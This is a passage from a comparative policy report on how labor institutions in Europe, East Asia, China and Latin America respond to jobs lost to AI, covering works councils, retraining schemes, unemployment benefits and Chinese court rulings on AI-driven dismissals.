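Some uses of AI fall outside these rules. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts, so the company could not see what they typed or otherwise monitor them.

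Judging an AI system also takes knowledge that few councils have. Councils could already call in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but they had to show that they needed one. Since the Works Council Modernization Act of 2021, the law has presumed that need whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the cost.

Few councils have used this right. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, surveyed 440 German workplaces in 2025, all with a works council and at least 50 employees. They found that 17% of the councils had called in an expert under the 2021 law, compared with 16% a year earlier, although the share of workplaces regularly using AI had risen from 50% to 62%. They also found that 28% of councils disagreed with management about what counts as AI. They suspect that the cost of experts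 is one reason for this disagreement, since the 2021 rule does not apply to ordinary software.

Councils have made faster progress with written agreements. The number of workplaces with an agreement specifically about AI rose from 4 in the 2024 survey to 31 in 2025. Among the 160 workplaces surveyed in both years, it rose from 2 to 12. But only 13% of the councils interviewed in 2025 had such an agreement.

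A council's influence depends heavily on management. About half of the councils said management regularly involved them when introducing new technology, and fewer had a say in planning it. The rest often had to fight for rights the law already guarantees. They clashed with management over how long to test AI systems, whether to bring in experts and how to handle performance data.

Where AI had made a firm more productive, 82% of managers said they used the gain to improve products or remove errors, 70% to reduce overtime and 40% to save on staff. About a third of managers and a third of works councils thought AI had slightly reduced the number of jobs. Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter from a union-linked foundation, reports more optimistic results from a different survey. In 2025, only 5.5% of works councils at private firms that had introduced AI expected it to cut jobs, while 12.5% expected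 it to create some. The first survey focused on larger workplaces in industries well suited to AI, which may explain part of the difference.

Both surveys covered only workplaces with a council, so neither can show whether councils saved any jobs. The paper on the second survey suggests that they did, partly because staff at the surveyed workplaces received a lot of training in using AI. But firms that want to keep their staff may simply be more likely to train them and to work well with a council.

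### Short-time work and the training allowance

Short-time work is for temporary slumps. Suppose an insurer halves the hours of a clerk who takes home €2,000 a month. The clerk still earns about €1,000, and the state pays 60% of the missing €1,000, for a total of about €1,600. Parents receive 67%. The government has extended the maximum period from 12 months to 24 until the end of 2026, according to *Arbeits- und sozialpolitische Maßnahmen des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales* (Springer, Schielke-Ziesing and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right party AfD. The extension responds to weak industrial demand, not to AI.

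An insurer whose AI has taken over claims should not qualify for short-time work, because the rules exclude work that a firm loses purely through its own reorganization. The labor ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung und Digitalisierung der Arbeitsförderung* (BMAS, 2026), would keep that exclusion. On paper, Germany has not extended short-time work to cover permanent automation, which would have been strong evidence of path dependence. It has a separate version for permanent job cuts, in which workers move to a "transfer company" that helps them look for work while they receive a short-time benefit for up to a year. Springer and colleagues estimate that this version reaches only 10,000 to 35,000 workers.

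The training allowance, or Qualifizierungsgeld, is better suited to AI-driven job disruption. Since April 2024 it has supported workers whose jobs are changing permanently while they train for another role with the same employer. The state replaces 60% of the take-home pay they lose during training, or 67% for parents. The employer pays for the course, which must last more than 120 hours. A clerk who takes home €2,000 a month and trains full time would receive about €1,200, or €1,340 with a child. Unemployment benefit would pay about the same, so the main advantage for the clerk is keeping the job. Employers can top up the allowance.

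According to *FAQ zur Weiterbildungsförderung* (2024), a guide from the national employers' confederation BDA, a firm qualifies only if structural change creates a need for retraining among at least 20% of its workforce, or 10% if it has fewer than 250 employees. If the insurer whose AI does the work of 20 of its 100 clerks has 150 employees in total, 13% of them need retraining, which meets the threshold. In a firm of 1,000, the same 20 clerks would make up only 2% of the workforce, too few to qualify.

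All but the smallest firms also need an agreement with their works council or a union. The allowance is therefore available mainly where workers already have representation, which makes it an example of institutional complementarity. This requirement may encourage firms to bargain, but it excludes many workers who lack representation.

A broader scheme with no such threshold helps cover course fees and wages while employees train, and pays more to smaller firms. According to Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, it stems from a 2019 law that Germany extended in 2020 and 2024. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, counted 67,200 new participants in subsidized training for employees in the year to September 2025, or roughly one in every 500 employees. This was an increase of 19%.

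The total does not show how many people received the training allowance. Two years after the allowance began, Springer and colleagues asked the government how many firms and workers had used it and how many dismissals it had prevented. The allowance shows what Germany is willing to offer, but without those figures it is hard to judge what it has achieved.

Much of the subsidized training has little to do with AI. The German government's reply to parliament, *Qualifizierung, Weiterbildung und Fachkräftesicherung in Deutschland* (2026), reports that 31% of the employees who started subsidized training were preparing for medical and health occupations, where workers are scarce. This training could still help a former clerk. Among people who finished training in these occupations, 84% had a job covered by social insurance six months later. But some would have found work anyway, and those who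 already had jobs may have stayed in them.

In a question to the German government, the AfD cited media reports of poor quality and misuse of public money in AI courses (Bundesregierung, *Missbrauch staatlicher Fördermittel bei KI-Weiterbildungen*, 2026). The government replied that it knew of no fraud in subsidized AI training for employees.

Employers still pay for most training in Germany. They spend more than €46 billion a year on it, according to *Berufliche Weiterbildung* (2025), a guide from the Bavarian business association vbw. The employment agency spent €3.3 billion on vocational training in 2025, including courses for unemployed people. The reliance on employers fits the theory that German firms invest in their own staff's skills, but it also makes training vulnerable when firms are short of money. In the first half of 2025, 45% of German workplaces supported staff training, down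 from 55% in 2019.

One idea in the ministry's draft law of June 2026 looks more Nordic. It would let employees spend up to four weeks trying out a job at another company while their current employer keeps paying them. An insurer could use this to help clerks move to new employers before cutting their jobs.

### Gaps in German protection

Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but most small workplaces have none. A clerk at a small insurer with neither a works council nor a union agreement has no say over new software and probably no access to the training allowance. Dismissal law still protects the clerk unless the firm is very small. The government also reports that 57% of employees at firms with fewer than ten staff take part in training, compared with 75% at firms with more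 than 1,000.

Young applicants have even less protection. The training allowance, like short-time work, requires an employment contract, and someone looking for a first job usually has to rely on family or a means-tested benefit. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026), in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, expect Europe's high collective bargaining coverage to lead firms adjusting to AI to reduce hiring before they lay anyone off.

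The German apprenticeship market is already weak. The number of places fell by 4.6% in the year to September 2025, while the number of applicants who had not found one rose by about 20%. The poor economy is probably the main cause, but these young people would be in the same position if the cause were AI. None of the German measures described above would replace the places that firms no longer offer.

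### Danish flexicurity

A Danish insurer that no longer needs a clerk's work can dismiss the clerk without negotiating a large settlement. A salaried employee with ten years' service gets six months' notice, but statutory severance begins only after 12 years and never exceeds three months' pay. Employers therefore have little financial reason to keep a job that AI has made unnecessary.

The second part of flexicurity is unemployment benefit, which replaces 90% of previous pay for up to two years. The benefit is capped at roughly 21,000 kroner a month, so people on average pay or above receive a smaller share. A clerk who earned 35,000 kroner would receive about 60% of previous pay, similar to the German rate. The Danish benefit lasts longer, however, since most Germans under 50 can claim theirs for at most a year.

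Denmark also does more for people at the start of their careers. New graduates who join an unemployment fund soon after finishing their course can claim a reduced benefit for up to a year, even if they have never had a job. If AI mainly reduces hiring, this may be the most valuable feature of the Danish system, though until 2023 graduates could claim the benefit for two years.

Active labor market policy is the third part, and unemployed people must participate in it to receive their benefits. Denmark has long been among the OECD's biggest spenders on active measures, typically devoting more than 1% of national income to them, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. In 2025 a broad majority in parliament agreed to simplify the system and cut its cost by more than 2 billion kroner a year. The politicians who backed the cut wanted less bureaucracy and doubted that much of the spending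 helped people find work.

Flexicurity needs no special rules for AI because it supports workers regardless of why their jobs disappeared. But it depends on other employers hiring. If AI reduced clerical work everywhere, two years of benefits and a bookkeeping course would only delay a clerk's loss of income.

### Union-run unemployment funds

In Denmark, Sweden and Finland, unemployment insurance above a basic level is voluntary, and most people get it through funds with close ties to unions. Members pay a fee, and the state pays for much of the benefits. People can join a fund without joining the union, but many join both, which helps explain why Nordic unions have so many members in offices as well as factories. Political scientists call this the Ghent system, after the Belgian city where it began. Norway instead has compulsory state insurance.

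This is the model for Hertel-Fernandez's American proposal, and its main weakness has already shown up in Sweden. In 2007 a center-right government sharply raised the fees that members paid, and from 2008 it linked them more closely to unemployment among each fund's own members. People in occupations with a high risk of unemployment then paid more for the same insurance. The share of Swedish employees in a union fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008, and many people left the funds too. Sweden dropped the link between fees and unemployment in 2014.

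A fund can survive heavy losses in one occupation because the state carries most of the risk. People who never joined one would still receive only basic support.

### Swedish job security councils and study support

Swedish employers and unions have jointly set up job security councils to help people who lose their jobs. The oldest, TRR, dates from 1974 and now serves salaried staff at private companies. Employers finance the councils through a small payroll levy. A clerk dismissed by an insurer with a collective agreement, for example, gets a personal adviser, help with job applications and sometimes extra money during unemployment or training. Since 2022 a public organization has provided basic support for people whose employers have no such agreement.

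The same 2022 reform created student support for people who want to change occupation or update their skills. It grew out of a bargain between employers and unions. Firms of every size gained the right to exempt three people from the rule that the last person hired is the first to be laid off. Swedish unions accepted this weaker protection of existing jobs in return for more support for workers changing careers, though not every union liked the bargain.

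The grant replaces 80% of pay up to a maximum of 5,773 kronor a week in 2026, or about 25,000 a month, according to *Student finance for transition and retraining*, a guide from CSN, the Swedish student finance agency. A clerk who earned 30,000 kronor a month would receive the full 80%, while one who earned 40,000 would receive about 63%. The second clerk could also borrow about 9,400 kronor a month. The support lasts up to 44 weeks of full-time study, or 88 weeks at half time, which is enough for a short vocational program but not a full degree.

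Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years and for 12 of the past 24 months. They must also choose a course that meets employers' needs, and CSN normally rejects training for occupations with heavy competition for jobs. This should stop people from retraining for work that is disappearing, provided that officials can predict which occupations will decline. CSN awards the money from a fixed budget in the order it receives applications.

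These conditions almost completely exclude young people. Of the more than 6,000 people approved by June 2024, only 19 were under 30, according to CSN's *Statistik över personer som har fått bifall på ansökan om omställningsstudiestöd* (2024). Younger Swedes can get ordinary student grants and loans, but these are not based on previous pay.

Waiting times have been a serious problem. Only 18% of the people who applied in the round that opened in April 2024 had a decision before their course began. CSN and Försäkringskassan's *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd* (2026) gives the figures for later rounds.

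| Applications opened | Studies began | Decision before the course began |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Second half of 2024 | 18% |
| October 2024 | First half of 2025 | 25% |
| April 2025 | Second half of 2025 | 63% |
| October 2025 | First half of 2026 | 48% |

Applications are delayed partly because two agencies have to handle each one. CSN checks whether the applicant qualifies and then asks Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, to work out the applicant's annual income under rules designed for sickness benefit. Most requests arrive at about the same time, and Försäkringskassan has no extra staff for the peaks. The two agencies found no cheap way to speed this up under the current rules, so CSN is looking into changes that would let it calculate income itself.

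The checks are also expensive. CSN's *Årsredovisning 2025* puts the cost of each decision at 2,764 kronor, about seven times the cost of a decision on ordinary student aid. CSN cleared its backlog in 2025 with extra money but warned that the situation would get worse from 2026. A clerk with a secure job can wait for an answer, but one who has already received notice may have to turn down a place on a course or risk months without an income.

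Any country that waits until AI layoffs have begun to build a retraining scheme risks similar delays. Sweden needed about three years to bring the queue under control, even though it had experienced agencies, cooperative unions and employers, and lower unemployment than in a real crisis. In August 2024, Finland instead abolished a similar allowance for adults who took leave from work to study, mainly to save money.

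### The European Union's powers and money

The EU can regulate products sold across its single market, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems partly as products. The EU has much less power over what happens to people who lose their jobs. National governments run unemployment insurance, schools and training. The EU treaties bar the EU from setting pay under its social policy powers, and EU rules on social security or dismissal need the consent of every member state.

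*Can Europe's social model survive AI?* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the EU's fund for displaced workers has €35 million for 2026–27. If a million Europeans lost their jobs to AI, that would come to €35 each. The fund helps pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs, and governments have to apply for the money case by case.

The EU has a larger fund, the European Social Fund Plus, with more than €140 billion for 2021–27. But the fund also pays for work against poverty and social exclusion, and national and regional authorities commit most of it to programs planned years in advance. They could direct more of it to workers affected by AI, but they would have to take the money from other uses.

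EU rules on AI at work are further along, but they cover only part of the problem. The AI Act classifies systems that employers use to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor people as high-risk, which brings duties on record-keeping, information and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing these duties by up to 16 months from their original date of August 2026. The duties concern how a system makes decisions about people, so they would not stop an insurer from using AI to do its clerks' work.

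The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. It gives workers a right to explanations and requires a human to make important decisions such as ending a contract. However, it mainly covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law.

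In late 2025 the European Parliament, which cannot propose laws itself, asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces and warned that AI could eliminate entry-level jobs. As of March 2026, according to Goodger and colleagues, the Commission planned to present a Quality Jobs Act in the second half of the year. The Commission's published plans focused on enforcing existing rules, with only limited additions. Goodger and colleagues want the act to require employers to assess how AI will affect jobs, workload and skills before they introduce it.

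Even a stronger act would leave national governments to pay for benefits and retraining. Schaefer notes that the countries facing the most disruption may have the least money to deal with it.

### New responses and reused schemes

The most important measures in these countries mostly predate generative AI or deal with economic change in general.

| Measure | Start | Designed for AI? | Help for people seeking a first job |
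|---|---|---|---|
| German experts for works councils | 2021 | Yes | None directly |
| German training subsidies for employees | 2019 | No | None |
| German training allowance | 2024 | No, for structural change | None |
| Danish flexicurity | Mostly 1990s | No | Reduced benefit for new graduates |
| Swedish job security councils | 1974 | No | Little |
| Swedish transition study support | 2022 law | No | None |
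| EU fund for displaced workers | 2007 | No | Little |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Yes | Rules on hiring software |

The measures designed for AI regulate how employers introduce and use it, while payments to people come from older or more general measures. Illinois and New York also place new duties on employers without providing new income for displaced workers, but workers in Germany, Denmark and Sweden already have much more support if they lose their jobs.

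Germany's response is close to what the theory of path dependence predicts. In January 2026 the government told parliament that it planned no fundamental change to the structure of vocational training, saying the existing system was flexible enough to keep up with new technology. Two months earlier, the 17 partners in Germany's national training strategy had agreed to continue it, with AI among their goals. The government also has an AI observatory that monitors the technology's effects on jobs, much like Britain's new unit.

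Another explanation is that these countries have had little reason to do more, since studies have not found large job losses there. Pietro Valetto, who co-wrote the March 2026 brief, told Schaefer that the EU had made no huge proposals because its welfare states were more comprehensive and dismissals slower than in the United States. Reusing existing programs may also be good policy, because a Danish benefit that people can claim without showing that AI took their job reaches them faster than a new program that requires officials to determine this.

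### Does protection slow adoption?

Supporters of the European model argue that benefits, unions and slower dismissals give workers time to adjust. Critics usually object that the same institutions discourage firms from using AI, leaving Europe with lower productivity and less money for its welfare states. Valetto accepts both points. He thinks European institutions can soften a crisis but warns that without productivity gains there would be less to share with workers harmed by AI.

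The objection applies much better to strict dismissal rules than to unemployment benefits and public training. Strict dismissal rules make reorganizing more expensive, and Canton linked them to less use of AI. Taxpayers and insurance funds pay most of the cost of benefits and training, so these programs give an insurance company no similar reason to delay adopting AI. Denmark has generous benefits and some of the highest AI use in Europe. Goodger and colleagues report that over 40% of Danish enterprises use AI, compared with less than 5% in Romania.

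Denmark's welfare state may not be the reason for its rapid AI adoption, since the country is also rich, highly digitized and full of service firms. But its example shows that a country can have both strong protection for workers and rapid adoption.

The effect of works councils on AI adoption is harder to judge. Disputes over testing and data probably delay some projects. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, managers most often named data protection and data quality as difficulties, but the published list of ten difficulties did not include resistance from the works council. Staff were more likely to accept AI where management involved them and their council, which could speed up its use, though cooperative firms may find any new technology easier to introduce. IAB's *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) reports that 24% of German workplaces used generative AI in 2025 and 67%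 neither used it nor planned to. Most German workplaces have no works council, so councils cannot be the main reason so many do not use generative AI.

Faster adoption would not determine how workers share in the gains. Phillip Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute told Schaefer that competitive firms "don't need to lay off workers." That may be true of a car maker that uses AI to win customers abroad, but an insurer can be competitive and still need fewer clerks. Federico Plantera, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, warned that an industrial policy for AI without a social policy would lead to inequality.

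## What happens in countries that fit neither model?

Most of the world's workers live in countries that are neither clearly liberal nor clearly coordinated. Hall and Soskice placed France, Italy and several others between their two types and wrote little about China, India or Latin America. In many of these countries, a clerk's contract matters at least as much as the country's type, because the law protects some workers well and others hardly at all.

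### Four more types

Other scholars have described types that fit some of these countries better. None of them was writing about generative AI, so the predictions here are inferences from their arguments.

In 1996 the political scientist Maurizio Ferrera argued that Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece had a southern type of welfare state. Their health services were open to everyone, but their cash benefits consisted of generous pensions for people with long careers in regular jobs and little for anyone else. People who got little from the state relied on their families. If that still holds, young and temporary workers will lose the most from AI, and their parents will support them more than the state does.

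Ian Holliday (2000) called the welfare states of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore "productivist," because their governments treated social policy as a means to economic growth. Such governments would likely respond to AI by paying for training well before they raise unemployment benefits.

Ben Ross Schneider (2009) described Latin American countries as hierarchical market economies. Family-owned business groups and foreign multinationals dominate these economies, unions are weak inside most workplaces, and people change jobs often. Since neither employers nor workers expect a job to last, neither invests much in skills. Large firms there will therefore probably buy AI from abroad and replace staff rather than retrain them.

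Andreas Nölke and Arjan Vliegenthart (2009) proposed a third model, the dependent market economy, to describe Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Foreign companies run much of the export industry in these countries, using skilled but fairly cheap labor, and make the big investment decisions at their headquarters abroad. An insurer in Munich or London could therefore decide to automate a back office in Kraków, and Polish unions and ministers would have little say.

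### France and Italy

In France, the state writes many of the rules that unions and employers negotiate in Germany. A French insurer must consult an elected employee committee before it introduces new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had started to pilot before its committee had given an opinion. A committee can delay a system this way but can't veto it.

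A French clerk's income after losing a job depends on the type of contract. Suppose two clerks each earn €2,500 a month before tax at a firm with fewer than 1,000 employees. One has a permanent contract and at least a year's service. If the firm dismisses this clerk for economic reasons, a support contract pays 75% of previous pay, or about €1,875 a month, for up to a year. The other clerk, whose fixed-term contract expires, normally gets the ordinary unemployment benefit of about 57%, or €1,425. A graduate who has never worked qualifies for neither. France's minimum income generally starts at age 25, although a program for younger people pays up to roughly €560 a month to those who accept intensive help with finding work.

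Training is less tied to the contract. Every French worker has a personal training account that gains €500 a year, up to €5,000, and keeps it when changing jobs. But a clerk two years into a career has only €1,000 to spend, and since 2024 most employees have had to pay part of the cost of a course.

Italy's main protection for existing jobs is the Cassa Integrazione, a wage guarantee fund that replaces 80% of the pay lost when a firm cuts hours, up to a cap of roughly €1,400 a month. Germany's short-time work scheme excludes firms that are merely reorganizing, but one branch of Italy's fund explicitly covers reorganization for up to two years if the firm plans to bring most of the affected staff back to work. Italy could therefore use its existing scheme to respond to AI-driven job disruption more easily than Germany could.

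Banks and insurers in Italy have separate funds, which have paid for a lot of early retirement. In 2024 the bank Intesa Sanpaolo agreed with its unions on 4,000 voluntary departures and 3,500 new jobs for young people, partly because technology was changing its work. The agreement was better for young people than Ferrera's theory would suggest, but it depended on strong unions and a profitable bank.

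In Italy, unemployment benefit lasts for half the time a person has paid contributions over the previous four years. A clerk with four years of steady work can draw it for two years, while a temporary worker with one year of contributions gets six months. Italy also pays firms for the hours their employees spend in training. The funding round that opened in 2024 had an initial €730 million and listed AI among the eligible skills. Like the German training allowance, this scheme helps people who already have an employer.

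A government can narrow the gap between permanent and temporary workers. Spain restricted temporary contracts in 2021, and the share of employees on them fell from about 25% to about 16% within three years. Studies of generative AI have mostly compared age groups and occupations rather than contract types, so it is too early to say whether temporary workers in southern Europe are losing more from it.

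### Japan and South Korea

Large Japanese companies have a custom of jobs for life, and courts reinforce it by rejecting many dismissals when the employer has not first tried alternatives such as transfers. In 2017, the Mizuho bank group announced that technology would let it cut 19,000 jobs, nearly a third of its workforce. It planned to do this over about ten years, mainly by not replacing people who left. High dismissal costs should lead employers to wait in this way.

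Around 37% of Japanese employees are outside this system, in part-time, fixed-term or agency jobs. Companies can let many of these workers' contracts expire and have less reason to train them.

In 2022 the Japanese government promised ¥1 trillion over five years for reskilling. Employment insurance now refunds up to 80% of the cost of some longer courses. Since October 2025 it has also paid an allowance, equal to unemployment benefit, to employees who take at least 30 days of unpaid leave to study. Employees must have been insured for five years to qualify, which rules out most people in their early twenties. Japan will also extend employment insurance to more part-time workers in October 2028, when the minimum hours needed to qualify will fall from 20 a week to 10.

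South Korea has a similar divide. About 38% of its employees are non-regular, and only a little over half of them have employment insurance, compared with more than 90% of regular employees. Its public training card is open to both groups and to the unemployed, and provides 3 million won (about $2,200) over five years, or up to 5 million for some people, though many users pay part of the training fee. Both countries' emphasis on training fits Holliday's description, but training support does little to help people pay rent and other living costs.

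The most prominent Korean dispute about automation involves some of the country's best-protected workers. Hyundai Motor plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and then at other plants. In January 2026, Hyundai's Korean union warned that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement" (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026). The union then demanded guaranteed employment in that year's wage talks. More than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). In July, the union held a partial strike, its first over humanoid robots (Yoo, *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, 2026).

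The strikes reduced Hyundai's production by about 55,200 vehicles, but the union won much less on robots than it had demanded. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports that the company agreed to share information about new projects and respond jointly with the union to changes in the industry. Both sides also accepted that AI and robotics were essential to the company's survival. Choi's *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor* (2026) lists the other terms, including higher pay, bonuses, company shares and 500 new production jobs by the end of 2028. None of the reported terms guarantees existing jobs or gives the union a veto over robots.

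The union may get another chance. The robots will start in Georgia, where it has no members, but Hyundai will need its cooperation before using them widely in Korea. Workers at Hyundai's suppliers have much less influence. A law in force since March 2026 lets subcontracted workers bargain with the main company if it effectively controls their working conditions, and lets unions strike over some business decisions. If subcontracted workers manage to use it, the law could help them more than another training program would.

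### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

A Chinese employer can dismiss a worker when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on a new one. The courts have had to decide whether the arrival of AI counts as such a change.

The best-known case concerned a man surnamed Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou and earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI models took over the work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and ended his contract after he refused (Hangzhou Municipal Government, *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, 2026). The city's intermediate court found the dismissal unlawful in a ruling published in April 2026. It reasoned that a major change normally means something like a merger or relocation, that the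 company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar conclusion about a map data collector, in a case the city published in December 2025. The panel said the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk to its employees. China Daily reports that a court in Guangzhou also ruled for a graphic designer who lost a job to AI in 2024.

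Other courts have disagreed. Legal60's *AI-Driven Structural Layoffs in China*, a legal commentary, lists courts in Shanghai, Tianjin and Handan that accepted technological replacement as a major change. Cases that officials publish as models guide later decisions, but they don't bind every court as a precedent would in the United States.

The rulings could still change an employer's decision. Severance in China is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal costs twice as much. A clerk with ten years' service would therefore receive 20 months' pay instead of 10. The insurer in the earlier example would dismiss its 20 clerks at once only if that cost less than 15 months' pay each, so it does better to wait if courts treat replacement by AI as unlawful.

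But that insurer could instead use a separate article of the same law, which allows layoffs after a major technological upgrade if the firm needs to cut at least 20 people, or 10% of its staff, and has already tried changing their contracts. The firm must consult the workers or their union, notify the labor authorities and keep certain protected employees. It would then owe the ordinary 10 months' pay. The rulings therefore protect a worker dismissed alone, like Zhou, better than a whole department laid off together.

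Workers also benefit only if they bring a case. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* argues that employers face little risk because, at worst, they usually have to pay the severance they already owed. The legal penalty is higher than that, but the argument may be realistic if few workers bring cases.

### China's employment policy and unemployment insurance

The Chinese government wants AI to spread quickly and unemployment to stay low. Its AI Plus initiative aims for 70% adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an employment plan that runs to 2030. According to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*, the plan calls for research into an early-warning mechanism and a system to monitor AI's effect on jobs. Neither exists yet. Unlike its predecessor, the plan sets no target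 for new urban jobs.

Some people close to the government want to go further, though their ideas are not official policy. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, has proposed special unemployment insurance for jobs vulnerable to AI. The labor economist Cai Fang has suggested exploring a universal basic income.

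China's existing unemployment insurance covered about 246 million people at the end of 2024, or roughly a third of the workforce, according to official statistics. But only about 3.5 million people were drawing benefits at the end of 2023, or about one recipient for every seven unemployed people in the cities. The benefit is also low, because local governments set it below the minimum wage. Zhou would have received about a tenth of the old salary.

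Many of those without insurance are among the roughly 320 million people in what the government calls flexible employment, such as delivery riders and the self-employed. The rulings on AI don't help most of them either, because a court can't find a dismissal unlawful if there was no employment contract. However, Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026) reports that spending on unemployed people grew by 34% in 2025, to 161.6 billion yuan.

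### Does a thin safety net slow AI down?

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in The Korea Times that China's weak welfare state will make it politically risky to deploy AI quickly. China's public social spending is only around 10% of national income, less than half the OECD average. Workers are more likely to accept the technology if the state can credibly promise support, but if losing a job means poverty, they will resist it, and a government that fears unrest will slow it down. Governments can also repress resistance, as South Korea and Taiwan did while they industrialized, but those two governments could offer workers factory jobs and rising living standards in return. Frey thinks China has less to offer now that growth is slowing and AI threatens educated young people as well as factory workers.

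Carl Frey draws historical support from research by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun on England's Old Poor Law, which required parishes to provide for the poor. Counties that spent more on relief had fewer riots during industrialization, but this doesn't show that machines spread faster there.

Chinese authorities appear to have slowed some automation to protect jobs. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, and Scanlon reports that the authorities then froze new approvals for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its use of autonomous vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers. Carl Frey mentions a more recent suspension of robotaxi licenses, but it followed a mass failure of the vehicles in Wuhan, so it is weak evidence that the government was protecting jobs.

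AI adoption has been less restrained in offices. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. The government has also kept its adoption targets. It seems to intervene mainly where many people do the same visible job and can protest together, which is harder for a few dozen clerks in an insurance office.

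Comparisons between countries don't support a simple version of the argument either. Most unemployed Americans receive no benefits, yet American workers use generative AI more than Europeans do. Use is also high in Denmark and Norway, where benefits are generous. South Korea's experience suggests that resistance depends more on whether workers are organized than on whether they are poor. The workers who struck over robots were well-paid union members, while non-regular workers with no unemployment insurance had no comparable way to resist.

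So the argument is better at explaining why Chinese officials worry about AI than at predicting how fast companies will adopt it. A better test would compare Chinese cities with similar industries but different levels of unemployment coverage, to see whether officials intervene more often where coverage is lower.

### Informal work

Informal workers lack the protection of labor law and social insurance, either because their jobs or businesses are unregistered or because their employers ignore the rules. They make up about half the workforce in Latin America, and more than two-thirds in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras.

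Brazil shows why formal protection does little for informal workers. A registered clerk dismissed without cause can claim three to five monthly unemployment payments and has a severance account into which the employer paid 8% of their wages each month. A clerk who did the same work off the books has no employment record, no severance account and no practical way to enforce notice rules. Brazil's 1988 constitution also promises workers protection against automation, but Congress went decades without passing the law needed to apply it.

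By common estimates, nearly nine in ten Indian workers are informal, and many formal office workers lack unemployment insurance too. India's state insurance scheme for employees can pay half of previous wages for up to 90 days, but for years it covered only people who earned 21,000 rupees (about $250) a month or less. In 2025, the IT company TCS decided to cut roughly 12,000 jobs, mostly those of middle and senior staff, who would have earned too much to qualify. Since November 2025, employers have had to contribute 15 days' wages to a reskilling fund for each worker they retrench, but this rule also covers only formal workers.

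Informal workers are less exposed to AI than formal ones because fewer of them do office work. The main danger to them is that clerks who lose formal jobs to AI and can't afford to stay unemployed may start competing with them for informal work, such as driving taxis or selling food.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this for a typical Latin American economy where half of all work is informal. In the model, formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labor. People can move freely between the two sectors, which pay the same wage. The paper then simulates the five years after imported AI becomes 1% cheaper.

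The result depends on how easily firms can replace formal workers with AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution:

*Percentage rise in AI used per formal worker = elasticity × percentage fall in the price of AI relative to wages*

If the elasticity is 1.5, firms use 1.5% more AI per worker when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. In the model, this slightly reduces formal employment and expands informal work. If the elasticity is 0.8, AI mostly makes formal workers more useful, and employment grows in both sectors. Wages rise in both cases, but nearly four times as much in the second.

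In the main version of the model, formal employment falls only when the elasticity is above about 1.35. The threshold is higher than 1 because cheaper AI also lets formal firms cut costs, sell more and invest in machinery, all of which create jobs. If consumers switch easily from informal to formal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88.

Nobody has directly estimated this elasticity for Latin America, so the model can't show which outcome is more likely. It also leaves out much of what makes displacement painful, because it has no unemployment and assumes that a clerk who becomes a street vendor earns as much as before. The effects are also tiny. At an elasticity of 1.5, the loss of formal employment over the five years adds up to about 0.01% of one quarter's employment. The method was designed for small price changes and may not work for AI, whose price has been falling much faster.

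Montes-Rojas and colleagues suggest expanding unemployment insurance but warn that it may miss the people most affected, because it covers only formal workers. Cash transfers based on household income can reach them. Brazil's Bolsa Família supports around 19 million poor families whether or not any member has a registered job, though a clerk's household would qualify only after becoming very poor.

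### More types or a different theory?

In *The Future of Work in Diverse Economic Systems*, Friel (2024) defends classifying countries by type but calls for more types. Friel applies Hall and Soskice's five areas to the United States, Germany and Brazil to compare how far each country's institutions encourage firms to standardize tasks. Friel infers that the future of work will differ between countries according to that degree of standardization, and that governments should base reforms on lessons from countries of their own type. On this view, Brazil would learn more from Mexico than from Denmark.

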